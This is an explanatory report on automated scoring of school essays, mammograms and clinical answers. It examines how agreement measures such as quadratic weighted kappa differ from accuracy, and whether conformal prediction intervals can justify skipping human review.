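# Automated scoring in medical diagnosis and essay grading, and when human review can be skipped

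## Automated scores, human review and the proposal to skip it

Automated scoring is the use of software to assign a grade, a rating or a risk value to something that a qualified person would otherwise judge, such as a school essay, an X-ray image or a written clinical answer. It is already routine in some places. Ohio finished moving its state tests to machine scoring in the spring of 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). The main appeal of automated scoring is that it saves labour. Texas officials estimated that scoring the state's essays by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and require four to five times as many scorers, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). In breast screening, radiologists read hundreds of images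 a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, notes that there are too few radiologists for this work.

Human review is a qualified person's own examination of a case, before or after the automated score takes effect. Every review reduces the saving from automation, which eventually raises the question of whether some scores could stand without one. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people need to check less where the uncertainty around a score is small.

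### An essay and a mammogram

In July 2025 an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some essays from the state test, the MCAS, did not match their scores. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in the district, re-read three of them. Two of the scores looked wrong by a point or two. The scoring software had given the third essay a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue and counted roughly 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

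The effect of wrongly giving a student's essay a zero depends on the state and the grade. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that a low score in grades 3 to 8 had no consequences for a Texas student's grades or academic progress. But Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told KSAT in 2026 that a couple of points can decide whether a student graduates or has to attend remediation hours the next year. The scores also affect schools, since Texas grades its campuses from A to F on these results and can replace a district's elected board after years of poor ones. When an essay scores too high, the student may miss needed help, and neither the family nor the school has much reason to complain.

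The mammogram comes from a Swedish trial described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Commercial software scored each woman's breast X-ray from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each image scored 1 to 9, and two read each image scored 10. European screening normally uses two readers for every image, according to ecancer.

Suppose a woman with a small tumour gets a 3. One radiologist now reads her image instead of two. If that radiologist misses the tumour, she gets an all-clear, and the disease may be found later as an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define this as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the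 last scheduled one. The delay can matter a great deal because treatment is much more likely to succeed when the cancer is early. A healthy woman who gets a 10, by contrast, has her image read by a second radiologist and may be recalled for further tests, which brings anxiety and sometimes an invasive procedure she did not need.

### Engines, classifiers and judges

People speak of "AI scoring" as if it were one technology. At least three different things go by that name, and they fail differently.

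A trained scoring engine imitates human markers on a particular kind of task. ACT, the American college-admissions testing organisation, has one called CRASE. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes its parts, which read in the text, clean it up, measure quantitative characteristics of the writing (the features), and map those measurements to scores that people gave. For the current version, the team computed 39 features for each of 8,862 essays and fitted a statistical model that predicts the human score from them. The model returns a decimal, such as 3.589, which the engine converts to a whole number from 1 to 6. In the original version, the team set the cut points so that the engine would give each score in the same proportion as a human rater had. Because the whole procedure is designed to reproduce the markers' scores, nothing in it would remove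 any blind spot the markers had.

A diagnostic classifier takes medical data, often an image, and returns a category or a risk value. Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, is a convolutional neural network, a kind of model that detects patterns in images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening finds and about half of the interval cancers. Researchers can measure the second figure because the disease eventually becomes apparent, however the image was read at the time.

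An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to rate a text, usually against a written rubric. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model receives a prompt and a candidate text and assigns a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A judge can work without the thousands of marked examples that a scoring engine needs, so creating a new one takes little more than writing a new prompt. A judge can rate nearly any text, including another system's diagnosis, and Sheng and colleagues list clinical radiology among the fields where such judges have been useful.

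That last use needs care, because a judge that gives 5 out of 5 to the sentence "no sign of pneumonia" may have rated the sentence without processing the X-ray. Both the diagnosis and the rating can be wrong, and the danger to patients is a well-written wrong diagnosis that gets a high rating.

### What "skipping review" can mean

Whether a wrong score reaches anyone depends on who looks at the case besides the software, and "skipping review" covers several quite different changes.

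In the most cautious arrangement, a human decides every case and the software only helps. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, kept both radiologists for every mammogram and added software as a third reader, whose results the two radiologists could not see. Even if neither radiologist had flagged an image, a software score above a preset level sent it to the consensus conference, where radiologists settle doubtful cases. The software therefore adds to the human work rather than replacing any of it, with the aim of finding more cancers.

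Other programmes replace one of two human readers. ACT uses the CRASE engine for one of the two scores each essay receives. If the scores are within a point, ACT adds them; if they are further apart, a third rater reads the essay and settles the result. Massachusetts also gives every grade 10 essay one machine score and one human score. In England, a trial with nearly 700,000 women will test whether one specialist with software is enough for most mammograms. NHS England promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". In these cases, skipping review means giving up the second human reader. If the engine and the human make the same mistake, ACT's rule does not bring in a third rater.

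Routing goes further, because people see only the cases that a rule selects. The Texas Education Agency has an engine score every written answer first and then sends at least 25% of them to human scorers. The rule can be based on the software's confidence, and Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine did badly on low-confidence answers. It can also be based on the stakes. Since the 2025–26 school year, Texas has automatically rescored reading tests that fall within one point of the next performance level, as a district explains in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Ohio's narrower rule sends human scorers the answers that contain something the engine does not recognise. A case that the rule does not select is called a released case, and its automated score takes effect without anyone having examined it.

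In a random audit, people re-score a sample of cases regardless of the machine's confidence, and the machine's scores stand for the rest. Massachusetts comes close to this in grades 3 to 8. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the engine gives the first score and humans check 10% of the essays, but essays that the engine cannot score also go to a person. An audit can show how often the software goes wrong, but it doesn't help essays outside the sample until someone acts on the findings. In the 2025 failure, the checked tenth should have included about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores if it was a random sample, yet Boston.com traces the investigation to a teacher who happened to look.

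The remaining option is to review a score only when somebody appeals. Texas offers this in addition to its routing, and charges $50 per test unless the score changes. An appeal depends on someone noticing the error, caring about it and thinking a challenge is worth the trouble. North East Independent School District in San Antonio looked at its students' results and filed no requests because it decided that rescoring would not improve scores or campus ratings. That was a sensible decision about the district's money, but it did little to find errors. Appeals would be even less effective in medicine, because a woman wrongly given the all-clear usually has no way to know that there is anything to contest.

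Routing, audits and appeals can all leave cases that no human has seen. When two readers are reduced to one, a human still reads every case. So a trial in which one radiologist with software does as well as two radiologists is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist, but it provides very little evidence about whether software can replace the remaining one.

### Counting the errors

Judging whether a score is wrong requires a reference standard to check it against. For a mammogram, the standard can be a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample, or whether cancer appears in the following years. For an essay, it is the score that trained raters give.

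In an example with invented figures, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and software either flags an image as suspicious or does not.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false negative is a woman with cancer whose image the software did not flag, and a false positive is a healthy woman whose image it flagged. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the software flags, here 80% (80 of 100). Specificity is the share of healthy women whom it does not flag, here 95% (9,405 of 9,900).

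A clinic that released every unflagged image would send home 9,425 women, 20 of whom have cancer. It could truthfully report that 99.8% of its released cases were correct, even though it had sent home a fifth of the women with cancer. When a condition is rare, the percentage of released cases that are correct will nearly always look high.

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a figure showing that the German programme, with two readers per image, detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. A later cancer does not always prove that somebody misread the image. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) explains that some interval cancers went unnoticed at screening, while others are new and aggressive.

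The same table works for essays once there is a pass mark. If a pass counts as positive, a false negative is an essay that trained raters would pass and the software fails. But no test like a biopsy, and no later event, can establish what score an essay deserved. Crocker-Roberge's six out of seven is another reader's opinion. It is convincing because the gap between the scores is so large. If the scores were three and four, it would be much harder to say which was wrong.

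### The proposal and its standing

Sheng and colleagues put a prediction interval around each score an LLM judge gives. The interval is a range based on the judge's past errors on texts that people had already rated, and it is meant to contain the human rating with a stated probability (90% in their experiments). If two texts both get a 4 out of 5, but one has an interval from 3.67 to 4.33 and the other from 2 to 5, the second score is much less informative.

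From this they conclude that a wide interval signals an unreliable score, which they say might help in high-risk settings such as medical diagnosis. They say a narrow interval suggests more certainty, "thereby reducing the need for manual review", and give essay scoring as an example. In the terms above, this is a routing rule based on the interval's width.

The advice takes up two sentences in the paper's discussion section, and the authors did not test it. Their main experiments use judges' ratings of summaries (1,600 samples in one dataset and 1,400 in another) and of answers to reasoning problems (four sets of around 200 each). They include no student essays or diagnoses, and the authors name the limited range of tasks as the work's main limitation. In the discussion, they also give no width at which review could stop and no error rate that a school or hospital should accept among unreviewed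 scores. The advice refers only to "reducing the need" for review, which is a weaker claim than removing it.

The two examples are also an odd pair. A rule that sends cases with wide intervals to a human does not send those with narrow ones, so a hospital that adopted the warning would have to decide what to do with the cases that raise no warning. The interval also concerns human ratings; for the summaries, the reference standard was the average score of three raters. If the same method were applied to a judge that rates diagnoses, it would give a range likely to contain the score that raters would have given the text, but even a narrow range would not show whether the patient has the disease.

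In essay grading, the raters' marks are the only standard for checking automated scores. The authors warn that if the teachers whose marks calibrate the system underrate a certain style of writing, students who write that way may get unfairly low scores and wide intervals. Wide intervals would at least send those essays to a human reader. But if the teachers consistently mark the style down and the judge does too, the errors on past essays will look small, and the unfair score could come with a narrow interval.

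## Agreement with human raters, and how it differs from accuracy

Before an exam board lets software score essays, it usually has the software and trained raters score the same sample, then measures how closely their scores match. Researchers check LLM judges in much the same way. The result measures agreement, but people tend to read it as accuracy, and the two can differ widely. Software can have an excellent agreement figure while giving half the essays a different score from the rater. It can also match the raters perfectly by making all the same mistakes.

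### Three measures on ten essays

Suppose a rater and a scoring engine each score ten essays from 0 to 6 (the figures are invented).

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Engine | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same score from both scorers, here five out of ten, or 50%. The scores for four more essays differ by one point, which testing specialists call adjacent agreement. The scores for essay J differ by two points.

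Exact agreement is easy to understand, but it treats a one-point miss and a six-point miss as equally bad, and it gives credit for lucky matches. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a chance-corrected measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The formula is:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays to which the rater gave score i and the engine gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared gap (i − j)² divided by the square of the widest gap the scale allows. That divisor cancels out, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the paired scores to the average squared gap expected if the engine's scores were shuffled at random among the essays.

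The squared gaps in the table add up to 8, so their average is 0.8. Pairing every rater score with every engine score gives an average squared gap of 5.2. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.8/5.2, or 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine is harsher or more lenient than the rater overall. It is the engine's average score minus the rater's, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The engine's average is 3.2, the rater's is 3.0 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.61, so the SMD is 0.12.

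A second engine matches the rater on the first nine essays but gives essay J a zero instead of a six. Its exact agreement is 90%, far higher than the first engine's, but its QWK is only 0.40. It isn't obvious which engine an exam board should prefer.

### What the usual thresholds rule out

Most testing programmes take their thresholds for these measures from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a memorandum from the testing organisation ETS, gives the thresholds and some of the reasoning behind them.

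The best-known threshold is that QWK, or the correlation between engine and human scores, should be at least 0.70. At a correlation of 0.70, the engine accounts for roughly half of the variation in the scores (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest is error. The threshold excludes engines whose scores are mostly error, but it is not a demanding standard.

Another rule is that the engine's QWK against a human should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. This matters most when human raters are very consistent. If two raters reach a QWK of 0.90 with each other, an engine at 0.72 meets the 0.70 minimum, but replacing one of the raters with it would make the scores much less reliable.

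The SMD should stay within 0.15 in either direction, because an engine could rank essays almost as the raters do but mark every student slightly low, which would fail some students near the pass mark. Where Texas can compare the engine with pairs of human readers, it also applies a rule from PARCC, a group of American states that developed shared school tests. Under this rule, the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scores should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the readers' rate of exact agreement with each other.

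The first engine in the table meets both thresholds that apply to it, with a QWK of 0.85 and an SMD of 0.12, even though it took two points off the best essay. None of the thresholds limits how large a single error can be or how often large errors can occur.

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues explain in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) that the 2012 framework calls for much more than these numbers. Under the framework, test makers should first check the quality of the human scores. They should also find out which kinds of response make an automated score invalid and study how automation affects the final decisions about candidates. Those steps take longer, and researchers often skip them. Wilkens and colleagues complain that most studies in the field use the same English dataset and report a single metric.

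### A high QWK with half the scores different

QWK can be high even when the engine and human readers often give different scores. In spring 2024 the Texas Education Agency compared its engine with human readers on a random sample of test answers. For the quality of ideas in the grade 10 essay, scored from 0 to 6, QWK was 0.87 across 41,233 essays. Exact agreement was 49.8%. Another 38.0% of the scores were one point apart, and 12.2%, or about 5,000 essays, were further apart.

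These results are consistent because QWK depends on how well the engine separates weak essays from strong ones, and it separated them well. The scores were widely spread, with a standard deviation of about two points, so pairing them at random would have produced an average squared gap of around 8.5. The actual average was about 1.1.

Some of the mismatches are also less serious than they sound. Texas gets its 0-to-6 score by adding the marks of two readers who each use a 0-to-3 scale, so an odd total means the readers disagreed by a point. To match a score of 5 exactly, the engine has to reproduce that disagreement. On the 0-to-3 scale, the two readers gave the same mark 59.6% of the time, with a QWK of 0.75. The two models that the engine combines each matched a reader slightly more often, 62.3% and 63.9% of the time, with QWKs of 0.79 and 0.81.

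Texas gives each of its eight essays one score for ideas and one for conventions such as grammar and spelling. On the reported scales, exact agreement ranged from 49% to 61% and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) from 0.81 to 0.92. All sixteen scores passed, but Texas has no human–human figure on the summed scale, so it could apply only the 0.70 floor and the limit on standardized mean difference (SMD) there.

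### Prompting a language model to mark essays

The Texas engine was trained on thousands of answers that people had already scored. A lecturer who gives a chatbot an essay and a rubric is using a quite different method, and the evidence on it is much less settled.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values taken from 38 of them ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. The researchers did not calculate an average because the studies differed too much in their essays, their models and which results they reported (some gave only their best). Within one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset.

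Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and example essays, and when the essays came from standard research datasets rather than ordinary classroom work. Li and colleagues say nobody has tested these tendencies systematically. The synthesis also has gaps. Only three studies looked at primary school pupils, and 53 used essays in English. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, so much of the evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced.

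Newer models have not solved the problem. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. Staff had already marked the work as part of students' degrees. The researchers wrote 27 versions of the marking prompt, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and whether the model marked each criterion separately. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

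The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at the other two universities. No prompt suited all the models. Providing the full rubric made Gemini's marks worse and didn't help the other two models. This runs against the tendency in the earlier studies, which is a reason to be wary of general advice on how to prompt models to mark.

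All three models gave marks closer to the middle than staff did. When staff marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the models' combined mark was 11.6 points too high for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for first-class work (70 and above). It was nearly right for work marked in the low 60s. A university that checked only the average mark might notice little wrong, even though students at both ends would get the wrong degree class.

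The attempts to fix this show that QWK and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Claude's marks were too low overall, so the researchers added 3.9 points to each one, which cut the average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. They then tried stretching the marks to match the spread of the human ones. This raised QWK from 0.393 with no correction to 0.491, the highest of the three versions, but it also gave the largest average error, 7.58 points, because stretching enlarged the errors along with the real differences.

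Some of the disagreement may come from the human markers. Each assignment had only one final mark, so the study could not measure how well two members of staff would have agreed. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on university marking that found correlations between human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's correlation at Cambridge, 0.67, falls inside that range, but the figures at the other two universities were near the bottom of the range or below it. The models also had no marked examples to work from, and a system trained on a university's own marking might do better.

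### A trained scorer with a better reference

Wilkens and colleagues tested automated scorers on the TCF, a French language certificate used for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. They built eight versions around CamemBERT, a French language model, and trained them on 27,683 essays that two raters had each placed on the six-level European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. These scorers are closer to the Texas engine than to a prompted chatbot.

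On this first set of essays, QWK was 0.88 or 0.89, and exact agreement was between 54% and 60%. Almost all the other scores were off by one level. The human raters' own ratings helped set the reference level, so their higher rate of exact agreement with it, 75%, doesn't show that they were more accurate. The two raters agreed exactly with each other on only about half of the essays.

So the team used a second set of 961 essays, each scored by between 9 and 55 raters. With that many raters, one person's opinion has little effect on the reference. The best model matched the reference 67% of the time, with a QWK of 0.92. Two raters picked at random from each essay's pool matched it 59% and 65% of the time, with QWKs of 0.88 and 0.89. The model therefore agreed with the reference more closely than either rater did, reversing the order found on the first set. The second set also had a different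 mix of levels, so better labels may not explain the whole change.

The researchers warn against reading this as superhuman performance. Their models depend heavily on spelling, which caused some of their worst errors. One candidate consistently typed è instead of e, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French speaker could read the essay easily, but the model could not score it properly. The models also cannot detect off-topic essays. France Éducation International, which runs the test, has started using an automated engine alongside human raters.

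### Judges of clinical answers

Physicians' time is expensive, so medical researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. They need to check the model's grades against physicians' grades, and also check how well physicians agree with each other.

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests how well models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for a good response, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This is easier than scoring a whole answer out of 5, because each decision is a yes or no about something specific.

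HealthBench validated its grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with physicians' on 34 widely used criteria, and scored each physician against other physicians in the same way. It used macro F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it fails, so a grader cannot score well by marking every criterion as met. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven areas and above the bottom third of physicians in all seven.

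This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for a typical physician for comparing models on these criteria. It comes from the company that makes both the grader and some of the models it grades, so an outside replication would be valuable. It is weaker evidence about whether the advice was safe, because the physicians judged only text and nobody tracked patient outcomes.

*Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' ratings of patient-record summaries with human ratings. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the summaries) of about 0.82 with human evaluators. Seven physicians who used the same rating form in an earlier study reached about 0.87 with each other. The two figures come from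 different sets of ratings, so the small gap between them doesn't mean much. The median difference between the judge's scores and the humans' was zero, which suggests that the judge wasn't generally harsher or more lenient. But the median would still be zero if the judge had missed a dangerous omission in one summary out of fifty.

Judging a diagnosis can be easier or harder than either of these tasks, depending on what the judge sees. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested AI systems on 304 published cases and had a judge compare each proposed diagnosis with the one the journal had printed. Such a judge mostly has to recognise when two terms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", mean the same thing. In a clinic, nobody has the final answer yet, so high agreement with physicians on the matching task would be almost no evidence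 that the same judge could spot a wrong diagnosis in a new patient.

### "It agrees with us as well as we agree with each other"

Results like those from Texas and HealthBench lead naturally to an argument for replacing human raters with software. Because the software agrees with two qualified people as much as they agree with each other, the argument goes, nothing gets worse if it replaces one of them, or perhaps both.

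This argument works under certain assumptions. Suppose every rating is a true score, meaning the average that all qualified raters would give, plus that rater's own random error. If the correlation between two raters is r, each rater's correlation with the true score is √r. If the software's correlation with a rater is also r, and its errors are unrelated to the rater's, then its correlation with the true score is r/√r = √r, which makes it exactly as good as one human rater.

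Casabianca and colleagues give an example from an English test for schoolchildren. On a question that asked pupils to describe a picture, the correlation between two raters was 0.823. Software that predicted the true score perfectly would correlate with a single rater at √0.823, or 0.91. The engine's correlation with the true score was 0.993, which implies about 0.90 with a single rater. The engine agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other because its scores were close to their average and did not contain their random errors. We should expect this of a good engine, as in the Texas result.

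But the calculation assumes that errors are random and independent, and it defines the true score as the average score raters would give. An essay-scoring engine that copies a bias shared by all its raters therefore gets a perfect result, as does a clinical judge that copies a bias shared by all its physician raters.

Shared errors matter even more when the software is meant to check a person's work, because a second reader is useful for noticing what the first one missed. In the French study, raters agreed with each other 78% of the time on essays that all the models in the comparison got right, but only 63% of the time on essays that all the models got wrong. The software tended to struggle with the same essays people did, and those are the essays where a second opinion would be most useful.

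Using several models helps little. Corsi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the staff least. A university that used one model to check another's marks would often miss errors because both models had made the same mistake.

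Two scoring systems with identical agreement figures can also do very different kinds of damage if they operate at different scales. A careless human marker affects only the essays he or she grades, while a flaw in an engine that scores a whole state affects every student whose writing triggers it.

### Large errors in a large sample

A statistic averaged over many essays can hide a rare but severe error. In the table of ten essays, changing one score from six to zero lowered QWK to 0.40. If an exam board tests the engine on 1,000 essays with the same spread of scores, and the engine scores 999 exactly right but gives one top essay a zero, QWK is 0.994, which no exam board would investigate.

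The Massachusetts failure in 2025 affected just under two essays in every thousand. Even if each error had turned a six into a zero, and all the other scores were correct, QWK in this example would still have been about 0.99.

People also make severe errors, so a fair comparison would report how often the software and a second human rater each miss by two points or more. The sample would need to be large enough to contain a reasonable number of such misses. If a severe error happens once in 1,000 cases, a validation sample of 500 will most likely contain none. For this comparison, the percentage of Texas grade 10 scores reported as more than a point apart (12.2%) is more useful than the QWK reported with it.

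### When the human scores are the problem

A noisy reference can make good software look worse than it is, as the first French dataset did, or make the human benchmark look better than it is. When Texas retrained its engine a few days after the spring 2024 tests closed, most of the scored answers available were ones on which both readers had agreed. Human agreement in that sample was, in the report's words, "falsely high", so for short answers the state used human figures from the full random sample instead.

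Low agreement between human markers makes them easier for software to match. If two markers' scores have a correlation of only 0.47, software can equal that without being much good. Such a result suggests that one marker is not enough, and it does not show that the software is ready. The 0.70 floor is useful here because it does not fall when the humans agree poorly.

ETS researchers have proposed a measure that tries to remove the raters' noise. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) compares the software's scores with the estimated true score instead of with one person's rating:

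PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true score)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the software does no better than giving everyone the average score. Estimating PRMSE requires at least some answers that two or more people have rated. Casabianca and colleagues had seen one test question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. They were still looking for a sensible pass mark for PRMSE, but this case is a good reason not to rely on just QWK and SMD, the usual measures. PRMSE cannot remove a bias that all the raters share, because that bias is part of the true score.

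### When the disease gives the answer

In medicine, later diagnoses sometimes show whether the raters were right. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and two radiologists find the same 80. They agree perfectly, but both have missed the other 20. Now suppose software flags those 80 women and 10 of the 20 the radiologists missed. If the radiologists' readings are the standard, those 10 extra flags count as errors. When the 10 cancers later appear, it becomes clear that the software was right and that its sensitivity was 90%, compared with the radiologists' 80%.

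If the hospital had judged the software only by its agreement with the radiologists, it would have counted the improvement as a fault, and might even have preferred a system that copied them exactly. Later disease is an imperfect reference, partly because it leaves out the cancers that doctors never diagnose. But unlike agreement, it does not depend on what the radiologists thought when they looked at the image.

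Most written clinical answers are closer to essays in this respect. A biopsy can show whether a tumour was present, but whether an explanation was clear or a summary included enough detail depends on the judgment of qualified people. A single response can contain both kinds of claim, and a judge's good agreement with raters on clarity or detail should not count as evidence that it is accurate on facts a test could check.

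When a scoring engine disagrees with the raters about an essay, no later event can show that the engine was right. The best available substitute is to use more raters, as in the French set of 961, but that only gives a more stable measure of the same kind of opinion. The 2012 framework suggests a partly independent check, which is whether automated scores relate to other evidence of a student's ability, such as results on another section of the test, in the same way that human scores do. Wilkens and colleagues could not run this check because they had no such results for their candidates, and they note that researchers rarely have them.

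## Prediction intervals and what their width means

Quadratic weighted kappa summarizes thousands of scores at once, so it doesn't show how far off any one score might be. A school would want to know this before deciding whether to let a particular score stand. A prediction interval estimates this, and the proposal to skip human review depends on the interval's width.

Sheng and colleagues build their intervals with conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s. The method leaves the scoring model unchanged. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), it adds a measure of uncertainty to the model's predictions and works best when the user already has a model that seems to perform well.

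### Building an interval from 99 marked essays

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that were not used to train the scoring model, called calibration cases. Suppose a school has 99 essays that trained raters have scored from 1 to 6, and it wants intervals that contain the raters' score 90% of the time. The permitted miss rate, α, is then 0.1.

The engine scores all 99 essays, and the school records how far each score is from the raters' score:

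error = |engine's score − raters' score|

Split conformal prediction sorts the errors on n calibration cases from smallest to largest and picks the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". A school with 99 calibration essays and α = 0.1 therefore takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.9 points, the interval for every new essay is the engine's score plus or minus 0.9, so an essay scored 3.6 gets an interval from 2.7 to 4.5.

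This works because, if the new essay is the same sort of essay as the other 99, its unknown error is equally likely to take any place in a list of all 100 errors sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places. Whenever it does, it is no bigger than 0.9 and the interval contains the raters' score.

In general, the chance that the interval contains the reference score, called the coverage, satisfies

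1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

as long as no two errors are tied (ties can push coverage above the upper limit). With 99 calibration essays, coverage is between 90% and 91%.

The 90% guarantee requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how the engine works. Even a very inaccurate engine gets valid intervals, although they will be very wide. The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change their joint distribution. Essays drawn at random from a single exam session meet this condition, but essays on next year's topic may not, in which case 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

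### Why the basic version cannot select cases

Every essay in the example gets an interval 1.8 points wide (±0.9), whether it is clear and conventional or so strange that the engine cannot score it reliably. If the school reviewed every essay with an interval wider than some limit, it would review all of them or none. The basic version describes the engine's overall accuracy in units that teachers can understand, but it cannot be used to select cases for review.

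A review rule can use interval width to distinguish between cases only if the width varies from case to case. One way to vary it is to train a second model, on other essays, to estimate how large the engine's error is likely to be on each essay. The school divides each calibration error by this estimated spread, sorts the results, and takes the value at the same rank as before. It then multiplies that value by the estimated spread of each new essay. If the value is 1.8, an essay with an estimated spread of 0.2 gets ±0.36, a width of 0.72, and an essay with an estimated spread of 0.8 gets ±1.44, a width of 2.88.

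Another way to build a prediction interval is quantile regression, in which a model predicts a low and a high value directly, for example the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ratings that similar essays receive. The method then moves both ends by a fixed correction, based on how far real ratings in the calibration cases tend to fall outside these limits. Suppose the model predicts 3.2 to 4.4 for one essay and 2.0 to 4.5 for another, and the correction is 0.2. The final intervals are 3.0 to 4.6 and 1.8 to 4.7. The correction is the same for both essays, so the difference in width comes entirely from the model's predictions.

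A cruder option is to sort cases into groups and find a separate cut-off for each, so that the guarantee applies within each group. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tried this with models that use a 1-to-5 scale to rate answers to questions about images. They divided 14 kinds of task into easy, medium and hard. The average interval width fell from 3.55 to 2.96 on the easy tasks and rose from 3.63 to 3.78 on the hard ones.

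With scaled errors and quantile regression, the coverage guarantee holds however bad the estimates of spread are. If the second model produced random numbers, calibration would still find a multiplier that gave 90% coverage overall, but the widths of the intervals would be unrelated to how difficult the cases are. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that a narrow interval marks an easy case. Showing that requires testing the model that sets the widths.

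### How Sheng and colleagues set up their tests

Sheng and colleagues explain the method using the fixed-width formula, but their experiments use methods that let the width vary. When an LLM judge is about to write its rating, it has a probability for each possible answer from 1 to 5. The researchers record the logarithms of these five probabilities, then use past cases to learn what ratings people gave for similar values.

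In one example from the paper, a judge rated the same summary twice. The first time, it put about 64% of its probability on a 5 and 35% on a 4, and it wrote 5. The second time, it put 58% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, and it wrote 4. The two intervals were almost identical, 4.61 to 5 and 4.63 to 5, so the second score was outside its own interval. This can happen because the interval is a prediction of the human rating, and people had tended to give high ratings to summaries with this pattern of probabilities.

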